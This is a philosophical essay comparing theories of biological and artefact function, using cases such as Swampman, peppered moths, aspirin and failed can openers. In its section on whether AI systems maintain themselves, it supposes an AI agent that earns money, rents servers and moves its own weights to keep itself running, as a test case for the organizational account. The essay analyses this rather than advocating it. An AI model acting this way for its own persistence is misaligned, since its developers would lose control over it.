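The theory also distinguishes a defective sperm from an unlucky one. A sperm without a tail is defective because it lacks part of the structure that the Normal explanation of fertilization refers to. A healthy sperm that never comes near an egg is only unlucky, because it is not in the conditions under which its ancestors succeeded.

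### How far back to look, and what counts as selection

Millikan's definition is meant to cover words, customs and tools as well as organs. The philosopher Karen Neander (1991) offered a narrower one for physiology. In her definition, the function of an item X in an organism O is whatever "items of X's type did to contribute to the inclusive fitness of O's ancestors", provided that this effect also caused the genotype (genetic makeup) underlying X "to be selected by natural selection". Inclusive fitness includes an organism's effects on its relatives' reproduction as well as on its own, which makes it a promising way to deal with the honeybee's sting.

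Unlike Millikan, Neander thinks a definition should capture what people mean by "function". For her, the relevant people are today's biologists, who know about natural selection.

Neither definition limits how far back to look. The ancestors of penguins and emus flew, and selection once favoured their forelimbs for flight. Penguin flippers and emu wings no longer have that function, and nobody thinks an emu is malfunctioning because it can't fly. Godfrey-Smith addressed this in 1994 with his modern history theory, on which a trait has an effect as its function only if that effect contributed to its bearers' fitness in the recent past, and so helps to explain why selection has kept the trait.

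A trait that every member of a species has can still pass this test, because harmful mutations keep arising and selection keeps removing them. If no mutations arise for a while, selection has nothing to remove, so Schwartz (1999) proposed that the trait keeps its function through such a gap as long as it remains useful. It is also unclear how recent the selection must be. Paul Griffiths (1993) refers to the "last evolutionarily significant time period", but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many critics remain unconvinced.

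Garson's generalized version of the theory defines a function of a trait as an activity that contributed to the trait's differential reproduction, or to its differential retention, within a population. Differential retention means that some items last while others disappear, even if none of them reproduces. He applies the theory mainly to the brain, where some connections between nerve cells survive and others are lost during a single lifetime. If a connection survives because it does something that its rivals don't, it acquires the function of doing that, even though it has no offspring and no ancestor did the same job.

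This wider account could give functions to too many things. Hard pebbles on a beach outlast soft ones, but hardness in a pebble is not for anything. Garson guards against such cases by requiring a population whose members affect one another's chances of lasting. Connections in a brain can do this, but pebbles mostly don't. Whether adjusting a neural network's weights counts as selection in this wider sense is a further question.

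### Swampman

Anything without a history has no function on these theories. In Donald Davidson's story of Swampman (1987), lightning kills Davidson in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a nearby dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy. Davidson was interested in whether the copy has thoughts, but his story has become the standard way to object that historical theories deny functions to things without a history. People have also used Millikan's own case of the accidental double to make this objection.

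Suppose a valve in Swampman's heart tears. He becomes breathless and goes to a hospital, where a surgeon repairs it. Etiological theories imply that the torn valve was not malfunctioning, because it was never supposed to do anything. Millikan accepts this, and says that the creature "falls under no norms". But the surgeon would treat him exactly as she treats any other patient with a torn valve, and it would be strange to tell her that nothing was wrong with him.

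Millikan answers that Swampman's heart is like fool's gold, which only looks like the real thing. She thinks that inventing counterexamples is a bad way to test a theory of what something really is. We can imagine a world in which water turns out not to be H₂O, but chemists don't worry about that. According to the forum post *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, David Papineau has similarly replied that a naturalistic theory has to account for the actual world, not for every hypothetical.

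This reply works against the view that a theory of function must agree with all our intuitions. It is less convincing against the surgeon, who seems to know all she needs to about the valve without asking where it came from. The hidden nature of water is at least present in the water, unlike the valve's history. History adds an explanation of why hearts are so well suited to pumping, which Swampman's heart lacks because it was a fluke. The two sides disagree about whether that explanation is part of what a function is or only an interesting fact about most things that have functions.

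Dropping the history requirement also causes problems. The forum post distinguishes things that some process has in fact optimized from things whose structure merely looks optimized. If looking optimized is enough, then a patch of gas whose particles happen to spell "1+1=2" for an instant means something. According to the post, both options are defensible, and the choice between them depends largely on what one wants the theory to do. The post also suggests that Swampman's thoughts might start without meaning and acquire it quickly, as his brain adjusts them to his surroundings. Garson's theory appears to allow parts of Swampman's brain to acquire functions quickly too, because some of his neural connections will soon outlast others, though his heart would take much longer to acquire one.

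### The first of its kind

Swampman is imaginary, but every trait that arose by mutation had a real first bearer, and no earlier organism had benefited from the trait. In the standard story of the peppered moth, which Kingsbury notes is not perfectly accurate, soot from English factories darkened the tree trunks, and dark moths became harder for birds to see than light ones. The first dark moth on a sooty tree got the same protection as its descendants, but its wings did not have the function of hiding it. If the colour had faded the next day, that would have been bad luck for the moth, not a malfunction.

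Millikan's derived functions don't help here, because nothing in a moth is supposed to produce mutations for dark wings in the way that the immune system is supposed to produce new antibodies. So the etiological theorist has to say that some later moth's dark wings had a function, although the first moth's identical wings had none. Kingsbury describes the minimal history that might give a trait a function, in which one ancestor with the trait outreproduced competitors who lacked it, because of what the trait did, and then passed it on. On this proposal, a function could appear as early as the second generation.

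That seems tolerable, since people call a mutation lucky when it first appears and stop calling it luck once it has spread through a species for a reason. It would be more troubling if the first moth's wings could malfunction as a heart can, but few people would be tempted to say that they could.

### Can a selected type have defective members?

In 2000, the philosopher Paul Davies argued that etiological theories don't allow for malfunction, although their supporters have long claimed that explaining it is the theories' great advantage. Selection favours hearts that pump over hearts that don't. If having the capacity that selection favoured is what makes something a member of the selected type, then a heart that can't pump isn't a member, just as driftwood that resembles an oar isn't an oar. It therefore doesn't have the type's function and can't be failing to perform it.

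The argument depends on what makes something belong to the type "heart". Ema Sullivan-Bissett (2017) answers the argument by adding a structural condition, so that a heart can belong to its type partly because of how it is built, even if it can't do what hearts do. Millikan's families suggest a similar answer, because a diseased heart comes from the same genes as a healthy one. On this approach, as *Millikan's Historical Kinds* points out, "heart" becomes a historical category.

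A related charge is that the theory is circular. A heart's function depends on the history of its type, and if its type depends on its function, neither can be determined first. Neander and Rosenberg (2012) reply that we can trace the trait's line of inheritance and divide it wherever selection for some effect started or stopped. An effect is the trait's function only if it was selected for in the trait's own segment. Someone could follow these steps without already knowing the function or the type. The procedure also explains why an emu's wings are not defective, since selection for flight stopped before their segment began.

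Together, these replies seem to defeat Davies's argument as it stands. A defective heart can still have ancestors that pumped and be built like other hearts. But the structural condition leaves open how much structural similarity is enough. Millikan had argued that no rule determines how closely a broken can opener must resemble a working one. Requiring descent rules out the driftwood, but it doesn't settle when a badly deformed heart stops being a heart. Some vagueness there is probably acceptable, as long as ordinary diseased hearts clearly count as hearts.

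Critics including Davies and Arno Wouters (2005) also doubt that biologists need the idea of malfunction. Sullivan-Bissett grants that they might be right about biology, but thinks that philosophers who want a naturalistic account of mind and language still need malfunction to explain how a thought can be false. That gives these philosophers a reason to look for a theory that allows for malfunction, but it isn't evidence that there is a standard hearts can fail to meet.

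### How much selection is enough

Natural selection also comes in degrees, and John Matthewson (2020) argues that this is awkward for a theory on which a thing either has a function or doesn't. Selection has favoured nose hairs, which keep out particles that might damage the lungs. But it has much more strongly favoured the channel that carries chloride ions across cell membranes, which doesn't work in people with cystic fibrosis. Matthewson sees no principled place to draw a line between enough selection to give a thing a function and too little. He suggests that functions may have to come in degrees as well.

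Kingsbury replies that the only principled place to draw the line is at zero. If any selection is enough, nose hairs and ion channels both have functions in the full sense, and we just pay more attention to the important ones. Matthewson had dismissed this idea because it would create a vast number of functions. Perhaps the noise of the heart once gave some ancestor a tiny advantage. If so, the theory's standard example of a mere effect would be a function.

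Kingsbury replies that her condition is harder to meet than it looks. Noses don't acquire the function of holding up glasses, because there were never noseless people who had fewer children because they couldn't wear glasses. A Bible in a soldier's breast pocket may stop a bullet, but that doesn't make stopping bullets its function unless carrying one becomes heritable. She allows that if the soldier's family makes a tradition of carrying one, the later Bibles start to look as though they do have that function.

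The same reasoning gives an odd result for Garson's patient, whose strange heart sounds led a doctor to find a life-threatening problem in time to save him. Suppose the sounds are heritable and he has more children than he would have had without them, while people with the same heart problem but without the sounds die young. His children's heart sounds may then have the function of alerting doctors. Some readers will think this is right, and others will think it refutes the proposal. Kingsbury says much more work would be needed to show that she draws the line in the right place.

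The extra functions could also matter for medicine, because if disease involves malfunction, each added function is another way to be ill. Matthewson worries that doctors could classify behaviour that society dislikes as a disorder. His example is drapetomania, a supposed mental illness said to make slaves run away. Kingsbury doubts that anybody will base a diagnosis on contributions to fitness so small that nobody has noticed them, but this is a guess about how people will behave, and the history of drapetomania gives some reason to doubt it.

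Joshua Christie and colleagues (2022) object that etiological theorists tell simple stories in which the environment stays the same, while real selection often changes direction. A zebra's stripes might at first deter biting flies. As stripes became common, the flies could evolve to prefer them, and selection would then act against stripes. The full explanation of why zebras have stripes would then include periods when stripes were harmful, but the etiological theory includes only the periods when they helped. Samir Okasha (2022) replies that the problem may be less severe if such systems usually settle into a stable balance. Garson (2022) and Kingsbury both defend using a partial explanation. Kingsbury adds that Christie and colleagues want to explain how common a trait is in a population, whereas she wants to explain why an individual animal has it.

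As the air got cleaner, tree trunks became lighter again and dark peppered moths became easier to see. Kingsbury says that dark wings still have the function of camouflage but are in the wrong place to perform it. Under Godfrey-Smith's recency condition, dark wings could eventually lose that function if they go long enough without giving any moth an advantage. The two theories could therefore differ on whether the same moth's wings are for camouflage, and examining the wings more closely would not show which theory is right.

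### What specimens are evidence of

Unlike Boorse's average, a standard fixed by history doesn't shift when most of the specimens are sick. If air pollution damaged every lung in a population, the lungs would still have the function that earlier lungs were selected for, and they would all be defective. A historical standard also applies to the lone fish with clouded eyes, even if it is the last of its species. The clouding is a defect if selection still favoured clear lenses among the fish's recent ancestors. But if its ancestors had lived in a cave for so long that selection for sight had stopped, its eyes may be vestigial, like an emu's wings, and not defective.

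The fish itself may provide some evidence about which of these histories is true. An intact retina and optic nerve would suggest that selection had been maintaining its sight until recently, and comparison with related species might show when the lineage moved into the dark. Even so, this evidence bears on the function only because it bears on what happened to the fish's ancestors.

This also changes how useful good specimens are. A heart that pumps well is useful to study because it probably resembles the hearts that helped past animals survive. But those hearts presumably made a noise too, and to learn which effect explains why hearts exist, the observer needs to know what would have happened if one effect had occurred without the other. A quiet heart that still pumped would be more informative than another healthy one, as would an experiment that stopped the pumping.

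Even a perfect record of the past might not identify a single function. Pumping, moving the blood and supplying oxygen all helped animals with hearts survive and pass on their genes. Neander's definition refers to "a/the" proper function, so it allows for several. The theory can exclude the noise the heart makes, but it may provide no basis for choosing among the effects that did help.

It is also often much easier to tell that a trait has been under selection than to tell what it was selected for. Feathers can attract mates, hold in heat and help with flight, and selection may have favoured them for different reasons at different times. Dimond and colleagues, in a 2011 study quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, had substantial data on theropod dinosaurs but still needed more information to judge whether early feathers were for display or for keeping warm.

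## Functions fixed by what a thing does now

Sea turtles dig holes for their eggs with their flippers. A naturalist who watches one dig can say that digging is one thing the flippers are for, without knowing whether selection ever favoured flippers for digging. Tugby, in *Teleology*, takes the example from Boorse and argues that not all functions need a history of selection. If he is right, an observer may be able to learn some functions from the specimens she observes, without evidence about their ancestors.

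### Cummins and the capacities of a system

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, argued that a part's function explains how the larger system is able to do something. He thought philosophers had been wrong to use a part's function to explain why the part is there.

Cummins gives the example of protozoans, which are single-celled organisms. Those in fresh water have a contractile vacuole, a small chamber that keeps the cell from bursting by expelling excess water. Some marine protozoans have the same chamber, although they have no excess water to expel. The chamber is almost certainly there for the same reason in both, so Cummins concludes that expelling water can't be the reason. This argument is not decisive, because an etiological theorist could reply that the marine species inherited the chamber from ancestors that needed it.

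Cummins's alternative is to start with something the whole system can do and break it down into simpler things that its parts can do. An assembly line can turn out a finished product because each worker or machine can do one task and the line combines the tasks in the right order. A worker's function on the line is whatever the explanation of the line's output says he contributes. Slightly simplified, the definition is that a part X has the function of doing F in a system S, relative to an explanation of how S can do G, if and only if:

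- X is capable of doing F in S, and
- the explanation adequately accounts for S's capacity to do G, partly by citing X's capacity to do F.

The heart's function is therefore to pump, relative to an explanation of how the body moves food, oxygen and waste. We rarely mention the explanation because everybody has the same one in mind.

To apply this definition, an observer has to find out what the whole can do, what each part can do, and how the parts work together. She can remove a part and see what the system can no longer do, or test the part by itself, and one working specimen may be enough for this.

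The heart's noise is a problem for this account too. Cummins considers an explanation in which every part of the circulatory system makes its own sound, the sounds combine into a characteristic noise, and the heart provides the beat. All of this is presumably true, so the heart seems to have the function of throbbing audibly. Cummins replies that such an explanation is hardly worth giving. An analysis is more interesting the more the parts' capacities differ from the capacity they explain, both in simplicity and in kind, and the more complex the parts' organization is. Explaining a noise by smaller noises does badly on all three criteria. He accepts that these are matters of degree, which leaves no sharp line between functions and mere effects.

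Many critics think his definition still allows too many functions. Bigelow and Pargetter (1987) point out in *Functions* that mist can make rainbows, but nobody thinks that is what mist is for. Tugby makes the same objection about oncogenes, genes that can cause cancer. They are disposed to damage organisms, but it seems wrong to call that their function.

On Cummins's definition, a tumour's function depends on what someone wants to explain. It may have a function in an account of how the body wastes away, though it has none in an account of how the body stays alive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some commentators consider this flexibility a virtue, while others think it takes the theory too far from biological practice.

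On Cummins's definition, Swampman's heart has the same function as Davidson's because it pumps just as Davidson's did, and its lack of history doesn't matter. The surgeon who repairs Swampman's torn valve thinks the valve is failing to do its job. But on the same definition, a valve that can't close doesn't have the function of closing, so it can't be failing to perform that function.

### Whether a broken part can malfunction

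The same problem arises for a heart that has stopped. A heart that a surgeon has stopped for an operation and can restart is still capable of pumping, so it keeps its function, but a heart whose muscle has died has lost both the capacity and the function. The standard complaint against causal-role functions is that no part can ever be too broken to perform its function. Cummins accepts this result, but people who want to keep the idea of malfunction can defend his account in two ways.

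One option is to take the standard from other members of the type. Most hearts can pump, and their pumping explains how most animals with hearts circulate their blood, so a heart that can't pump is defective. People often talk this way, but one specimen is then no longer enough to set the standard, and Boorse's difficulties with reference classes and with diseases that nearly everyone has come back.

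The other reply is that the standard comes from the capacity the analyst has chosen. If a doctor wants to explain how a body climbs stairs, a heart that can supply only a resting body falls short of what the explanation requires. Someone interested in a different capacity would apply a different standard. Bigelow and Pargetter remark that on a view like Cummins's, kidneys have one function for the anatomist and another for the chef. They object that biologists take organs to have functions whether or not anyone is interested in them. A defender can answer that the analyst's interest only determines which question she is asking, and the answer still depends on the facts. This seems right, but a person who doesn't yet know what a thing is for may not know which question to ask.

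Both replies also add to what Cummins wrote. Neander (2017) argues that explanations of how bodies and brains operate use two notions of function, a minimal one and a "normal-proper" one, and that neither is Cummins's original notion. She thinks normal-proper functions can be useful in such explanations even if they are selected functions, which play no causal part themselves. A physiology textbook does seem to describe how a healthy heart works, rather than how any particular heart works, and Cummins's definition alone doesn't identify which hearts are healthy.

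### A better chance of survival

Bigelow and Pargetter leave the analyst less choice by fixing the relevant capacity in advance. On their propensity theory, a part has a biological function if and only if it gives its owner a propensity that improves the owner's chances of survival. A propensity is a disposition, like the fragility of a glass, and something can have a disposition that it never shows. A bee's sting can therefore have a function even though most bees never use theirs.

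The propensity theory and Cummins's can differ about the same wing. Suppose pigeons settle somewhere with plenty of food and no predators, where flying only wastes energy. Cummins says their wings would still have the function of enabling flight, because flight is a capacity that needs explaining whether or not it helps the species. On the propensity theory, the wings would eventually lose that function.

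Bigelow and Pargetter also disagree with etiological theories about the first dark moth on a sooty tree. They would say that the moth's wings already had the function of hiding it. They think this lets a function explain why a trait survived, whereas defining functions by past survival makes that explanation circular. *Function, fitness and disposition* (1995) objects that their approach doesn't address the problem etiological theories were meant to solve, which is to explain why the trait is there at all. A disposition in the first moth can't explain how it came to have dark wings.

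An observer who accepts the propensity theory has to estimate the animal's chances of survival with and without the part. Unlike Boorse, Bigelow and Pargetter treat survival frequencies only as evidence of those chances. A useless trait can do well through luck, and they note that there are so many cases in biology that some very improbable runs of luck will have happened. They don't specify how much the part must improve the chances of survival to have a function.

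They also admit that the theory seems to give ordinary heart sounds the function of alerting doctors, which they agree sounds wrong. They suggest that we resist this conclusion because the noise is an unavoidable by-product of pumping and would be there whether or not a doctor listened. They add that a more careful version of the theory might exclude such cases.

A more serious difficulty is that the part has to improve the creature's odds of survival in its "natural habitat". Bigelow and Pargetter extend this phrase to organs, whose habitat is the rest of the body, and they require the rest of the body to be "functioning" and "healthy". A sound heart in a patient dying of kidney failure therefore keeps its function, which is sensible. The heart may no longer be able to save him, but it would help if his kidneys worked. However, their account of function now relies on the idea of health,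 so an observer who tries to learn which specimens are healthy by learning what their parts are for is reasoning in a circle. The account also relies partly on history, because when an environment changes suddenly, Bigelow and Pargetter would go on treating the old one as the natural habitat for a while. They accept that there is no precise moment when the new one replaces it.

On this theory, a tumour has no function because it doesn't improve the patient's chances of survival. A heart that can't be restarted doesn't improve them either, so unless the standard comes from other hearts, it seems to have lost its function, as it does on Cummins's theory. Swampman's heart should have its function from the first beat. Bigelow and Pargetter imagine a world exactly like ours that came into existence by chance five minutes ago, and they don't think its organs would lack functions. Swampman's natural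 habitat is less clear, since he has only just come into existence.

### Parts that help to maintain themselves

On the organizational account, what a part is supposed to do depends on how the organism keeps itself going. *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno Bergareche, 2009) defines functions as causal relations "subject to closure" in a self-maintaining system, which means, roughly, that the parts depend on one another in a loop. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, such accounts share two requirements. For a part to have the function of doing F, doing F must help maintain the system's complex organization, and that organization must in turn keep the part in existence.

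The heart meets both requirements. Pumping sends oxygen to the body's tissues, including the heart muscle, so a heart that pumps helps to keep itself alive. The throbbing noise doesn't help to keep the heart alive. The leak in the gas hose is a better test, because the escaping gas knocked out the scientist and so preserved the leak. Mossio and colleagues can probably exclude it because they require a system with differentiated parts that maintain one another, and a hose and an unconscious man don't form such a system.

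An observer has to trace the loop in both directions, for example by reducing the heart's output, seeing which tissues deteriorate, and checking whether the heart then deteriorates too. This requires no evidence about the heart's ancestors and, in principle, only one living specimen. Mossio and colleagues claim that it identifies the relevant norms non-arbitrarily. The body would fall apart without circulation whatever anyone wanted to explain, so the standard, unlike Cummins's, doesn't depend on an analyst's interests.

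A heart that has stopped for good is harder to judge. It no longer contributes to the body's upkeep, so by the definition it seems to have lost its function. *Organizational Malfunctions and the Notions of Health and Disease* tries to account for malfunction by appealing to the adaptive mechanisms of living systems. Exercise shows how this could work. When a person runs, her nervous system signals her heart to beat faster. A heart that stays at its resting rate still helps to keep her alive, but it fails to respond as the rest of her body requires. This seems to describe a weak heart well, but it fits a stopped heart less well, because a stopped heart no longer makes even the basic contribution.

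Swampman's heart has a function as soon as it helps maintain the body that maintains it. On some versions of the account, though, function depends on a part's past contributions, so his heart might not have one immediately. A tumour has no function in the patient's body because it does nothing to maintain that body. But many tumours cause blood vessels to grow, and these vessels then feed the tumour. If the observer treats the tumour as the system, the vessels may well have a function in it while the patient is alive. The account therefore needs a reason to treat the patient, rather than the tumour, as the system.

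Reproduction also creates a problem for the account. Cummins points out that in some species of salmon, using the sex organs kills the fish. Those organs do nothing to maintain the salmon that has them, yet they plainly have a function. *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions* (Saborido, Mossio and Moreno 2011) extends the account to functions that span generations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez object that once the loop runs through several generations, the account has the same structure as Wright's. If a line of salmon is what maintains itself, then today's sex organs exist because earlier ones worked, which is also the etiological explanation.

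### Whether an AI system maintains itself

Cummins's definition applies to a neural network as easily as to an assembly line, because it requires only a capacity and some parts that explain it. The organizational account requires a loop, which is hard to find in a chatbot. People buy and repair the computers it runs on and pay for the electricity. The chatbot's answers don't help cool the processors or preserve the weights, and an answer leaves the weights unchanged whether it is good or bad.

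Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) similarly conclude in *Transforming Agency* that large language models are not autonomous agents. They judge the models by embodied theories of mind, which hold that having a mind depends on having a body that acts in the world. A model fails their individuality condition because its own activity neither produces it nor directly affects it. It fails the normativity condition because it doesn't generate its own norms or goals. It also partly fails a third condition because it doesn't initiate and sustain its interaction with its surroundings. They call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks", which can carry out tasks that have a purpose without having purposes of its own.

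The organizational account doesn't require autonomous agency, since a plant's roots can have functions even if the plant is not an agent. But it does require something close to the individuality condition. If Barandiaran and Almendros are right that language models fail this condition, the parts of a language model have no organizational functions of their own.

One can object that living things depend on others too. A newborn can't feed itself, and a patient on a ventilator can't breathe unaided. Besides, a chatbot's outputs do help to keep it running, because useful answers attract customers, whose money pays for the electricity.

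The comparison with the baby is weaker than it looks. Milk comes from outside, but the baby's own heart and gut use it to keep the baby's tissues alive, including their own. The model has no parts that maintain it in this way. The argument from customers also implies, implausibly, that a hammer maintains itself, because people replace the broken handle of a hammer that drives nails well. The company that runs the chatbot, with its staff, machines and income, is a more plausible self-maintaining system. The model might then have a function in the company, but that function would be to help keep the company going, which is not what most users think a chatbot is for.

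The claim that a model's activity doesn't directly affect it is true of a single conversation but needs qualifying over longer periods. Developers often train models further on people's reactions to their answers, and sometimes on model-written text, so one version's outputs help shape the next. But developers decide which outputs to use and whether to make another version, so the process looks more like breeding animals than like an animal's digestion.

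The case would change if an AI agent earned money online, rented its own servers and moved its weights to new machines when the old ones failed. Some of its outputs would then maintain the system that produced them. Its dependence on a power station run by people does not seem to rule this out, since most households depend on one too. On the organizational account, whatever part of the agent paid the server bills would probably have a function. Dangerous medical advice from the agent would count as a malfunction only if it threatened the agent's upkeep, even if its developers had built it to give sound medical advice, because the standard would come from the agent's own persistence.

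## Functions of artefacts: makers, users and copies

A hammer does nothing to maintain itself, so if it is supposed to do something, that standard has to come from people. It could come from its designer, from how people use hammers, or from a history in which people kept making hammers because earlier ones drove nails. For an ordinary hammer, all three lead to the same function, which may be why philosophers have often treated artefacts as the easy case. They lead to different functions for a tool that never worked, or for one that people have also started using for something else.

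Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, imagines a Martian archaeologist who visits Earth after an explosion has killed everyone and destroyed nearly everything people made. She finds two objects, far apart, that are identical even under close analysis. She wants to know whether each is whole or a fragment, and whether it is a good example of its kind or a broken one. But she can't answer these questions without knowing what the objects are for, which is the same circularity as before. Eaton argues that their shape and materials will mostly just let her rule things out, such as trousers and antifreeze.

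### What the maker intended

Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, give four tests for any theory of artefact functions:

1. It distinguishes proper functions from accidental features.
2. It allows for malfunction.
3. It makes clear how a function is related to the artefact's physical make-up.
4. It leaves room for radically new functions.

The common-sense theory is that an artefact is for whatever its maker intended. It does well on the second and fourth tests, because a microwave oven that doesn't heat food falls short of what its engineers intended, and a new invention has a function as soon as somebody designs it. Neander, who defines the functions of organs by natural selection, takes this view of artefacts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* quotes her as saying that it is enough if the designer "believes or hopes" that the thing will have the desired effect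 and selects it for that purpose.

But a person can hope that an object will work without any physical support for that hope, so the theory fails the third test. De Ridder (2006), in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*, describes a mad designer who tries to build a spacecraft out of matchsticks, but what he makes isn't one.

The first test is also harder for this theory than it looks. Makers have many intentions, and not all of them determine an artefact's function. Houkes and Vermaas point out that a company may produce a phone to enlarge its share of the market, but nobody would classify the phone as a market-share enlarger. Users' intentions also cause difficulty. On Neander's view, someone who pounds in a nail with the heel of her shoe immediately gives the heel that function, which makes it hard to distinguish a function from a passing use.

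Eaton has two further objections. One is that it would take "magic or something like it" to transfer a maker's goals into an inanimate object. This seems weak. Baker (2009) observes in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* that nothing could be a driver's license in a world without beliefs, desires and intentions, and yet driver's licenses are real. A function might likewise depend on people without being in the object, and the history that Eaton prefers isn't in the object either.

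The other objection is that makers can be wrong about what their inventions are for. Edison saw his 1877 phonograph mainly as a tool for tasks such as dictation and resisted its use for music for years. That is a better reason to doubt that the first maker's intention permanently determines an artefact's function.

### What people do with it

If makers don't settle what an artefact is for, perhaps users do. The simplest version of this view, that an artefact is for whatever people regularly do with it, has trouble with artefacts that rarely perform their function. Eaton cites a survey in which people lost three of every ten paper clips and used only one in ten to hold papers together. Most fire extinguishers never put out a fire. The view also has the same problem with broken parts as Cummins's, since a spoon with a hole in it would no longer be for carrying soup.

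A defender could say that established use means more than frequent use. Offices buy paper clips to hold papers together, and people who bend them into other shapes know they are using them for something else. This seems right, but the defender then has to explain what else makes a use established.

### Copies of things that worked

Eaton's own view applies Millikan's idea of copying to artefacts. A paper clip is for holding papers together because earlier clips did so and people made more of them for that reason. The view also covers artefacts discovered by accident. Teflon came out of a failed attempt to make a refrigerant, but on this view it has a function because somebody noticed what it could do and made more.

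The copying view also allows functions to change. Eaton gives the example of the basset hound, whose long ears helped it to trap scent when people bred it for hunting. People in the United States stopped hunting with bassets long ago, but breeders still select for long ears, now because they look sweet, so the ears have acquired a new function.

Beth Preston's *Why Is a Wing Like a Spoon?* (1998) combines copying with Cummins's approach. Her theory is pluralist because it allows an artefact to have both a proper function, roughly in Millikan's sense, and system functions, which are Cummins's causal-role functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Preston's examples include plates, which are for holding food but also work well under potted plants, or in a stack to press the moisture out of tofu. *Doing Things with Things* makes the same distinction with spoons, which people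 also use to make music, transplant seedlings and open cocoa tins.

Preston doesn't deny that people design plates on purpose, but she argues that designers' intentions are not an independent source of function, because a culture reproduces those intentions along with its plates. People who grow up with plates learn to want them, and nobody could intend to put a plate under a potted plant in a culture that lacked either. So she thinks it makes little sense to ask whether the purpose or the proper function came first.

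This shows that intentions have a history, but they may still make a difference, just as people can say new things with words they learned from others. The argument works better for plates, which potters have copied for thousands of years, than for inventions. Houkes and Vermaas claim that every etiological theory at the time failed at least one of their tests, and the fourth test is the obvious problem for a theory based on copying. Preston has replied that one might give up one of the tests.

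### Use plans and the ICE theory

Houkes and Vermaas start from what people do with artefacts. A use plan is a series of considered actions for reaching a goal, some of which involve handling objects. A plan for making coffee, for example, includes putting water in the pot and grounds in the filter. Using an artefact means carrying out such a plan, and designing is mainly working out a plan and communicating it to other people.

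Their ICE theory takes its name from its intentional, causal-role and evolutionist parts. It states when a person is justified in ascribing a function to an object, relative to a use plan and a body of evidence. Slightly simplified, she is justified in saying that the object has the function of doing F if and only if:

- **I:** she believes that the object can do F, and that the plan reaches its goal partly because the object can do F;
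- **C:** she can justify these beliefs from her evidence;
- **E:** she has communicated the plan and these beliefs to others, or she has received the plan from others, with testimony that its designer held these beliefs.

Under the first condition, a car is for transport and not for making noise, since no step in the plan for driving to work succeeds because of the noise. The second condition rules out the matchstick spacecraft. It doesn't require everyone to be an engineer. De Ridder explains that a new user's evidence can be as simple as the writing on the package, while a designer typically has scientific explanations and test results. The third condition gives the function a history, though a short one, since a plan can spread from its designer to its users without any earlier generation of the artefact.

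The theory also distinguishes proper from alternative use. A use is proper if it follows a plan that society has adopted as standard, typically because recognized designers produced the plan. Opening paint cans with a screwdriver is an alternative use, so a screwdriver isn't a paint-can opener, although people use it as one.

Malfunction is harder to explain. De Ridder supposes that a joker has secretly removed the microphone from his phone. Until he finds out, he has good reason to believe that the phone can carry his voice, so he can justifiably ascribe that function to it, and the phone malfunctions. Once he discovers the joke, he no longer believes this. The first condition then fails, and the phone seems to lose its function just when he learns that it is broken.

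De Ridder's repair requires only a belief that the object has *or should have* the capacity. "Should" can mean that the phone would have worked without the interference, or that it ought to work given what its designers said about it. The first reading is a fairly ordinary claim about cause and effect. On the second reading, the user relies on the designers' word, so the maker's intention is still important to the theory when something is broken.

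### Aspirin's second use

People take a high dose of aspirin occasionally for pain and, under a more recent plan, a lower dose every day to prevent blood clots. Houkes and Vermaas conclude that the same tablet is a painkiller when someone takes it under the first plan and a blood thinner when she takes it under the second.

All three approaches can give today's aspirin two functions, relieving pain and preventing clots. Today's manufacturers can intend both uses, and they can also copy earlier tablets because those tablets prevented clots. Aspirin would still be only a painkiller if the original maker's intention fixed its function permanently.

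The theories disagree about a bottle of aspirin that was already in the cupboard when the second use became known. Its makers weren't thinking about clots, and no company had yet copied aspirin because it prevents them, so on the maker's view and the copying view those tablets were only for pain. On the ICE theory, they can acquire the second function as soon as somebody has good evidence for the new plan and communicates it. Suppose the old tablets relieve pain but don't prevent clots. The ICE theory could then count them as defective, which seems unreasonable, since they met every standard anyone had when they left the factory. The same question arises when a company deploys an AI model for a job its developers never considered.

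With enough chemistry and some living tissue, the archaeologist could discover that aspirin does both things. She would also discover that it can irritate the stomach, and she couldn't tell from the tablets which of these effects people wanted. Comparing good tablets with spoiled ones might not help much, since a spoiled tablet probably does less of everything. The leaflet in the box would help a great deal because it states the use plan.

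### A prototype that never worked

Suppose an inventor builds a can opener on a new principle and it never opens a can. On the maker's view, it is still for opening cans. A theory based on copying has trouble explaining how it could have that function, because the device is not a copy of anything that worked. Millikan would say it derives its function from the inventor's intention. Preston leaves out that part of Millikan's theory, and she can't appeal to a system function either, because the device opens nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theorists like her must either accept that failed prototypes have no function or make a special exception for intentions.

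The first option is less strange than it sounds, because the inventor's plan has still failed even if the device hasn't malfunctioned. Also, few inventions are wholly new. Eaton follows the historian George Basalla in holding that even the most novel ones modify something that already exists. A failed can opener might therefore inherit its function from the working can openers it modifies, although the first can opener ever made couldn't have got its function this way.

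On the ICE theory, the inventor could justifiably ascribe the function to her opener before its first trial if her calculations gave her good reason to expect success and she had explained the plan to someone. If the trial failed because a bolt snapped, she can say that the opener would have worked with a sound bolt. If it failed because the principle was wrong, nothing interfered with the opener, and only her word supports the claim that it should have worked. The third condition also implies that an inventor who tells nobody could not justifiably ascribe any function to her device, which is odd because telling a neighbour about it hardly seems to change what it is for.

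This is close to the worst case for the archaeologist, because her only specimen is a bad one. She could still learn something about its parts, for instance that a spring pushes a lever. *Engineering, science and biology* explains that the ICE theory also covers the functional roles people ascribe through physical analysis alone, without any use plan. But De Ridder, discussing an early steam engine, notes that even a complete physical explanation shows only that the engine *can* drive a water pump. The engine could also tear things apart. With the failed prototype, the archaeologist can't even observe the capacity its inventor cared about.

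### Devices that could never work

Unlike a failed prototype, a fertility talisman could not be improved until it worked. Philosophers say that it has a phantom function, which is a function people associate with a kind of artefact that cannot perform it. It is hard to deny that such things have functions, since amulets and useless medicines are common. But a copying theory normally requires some earlier copies to have succeeded, and no fertility talisman has.

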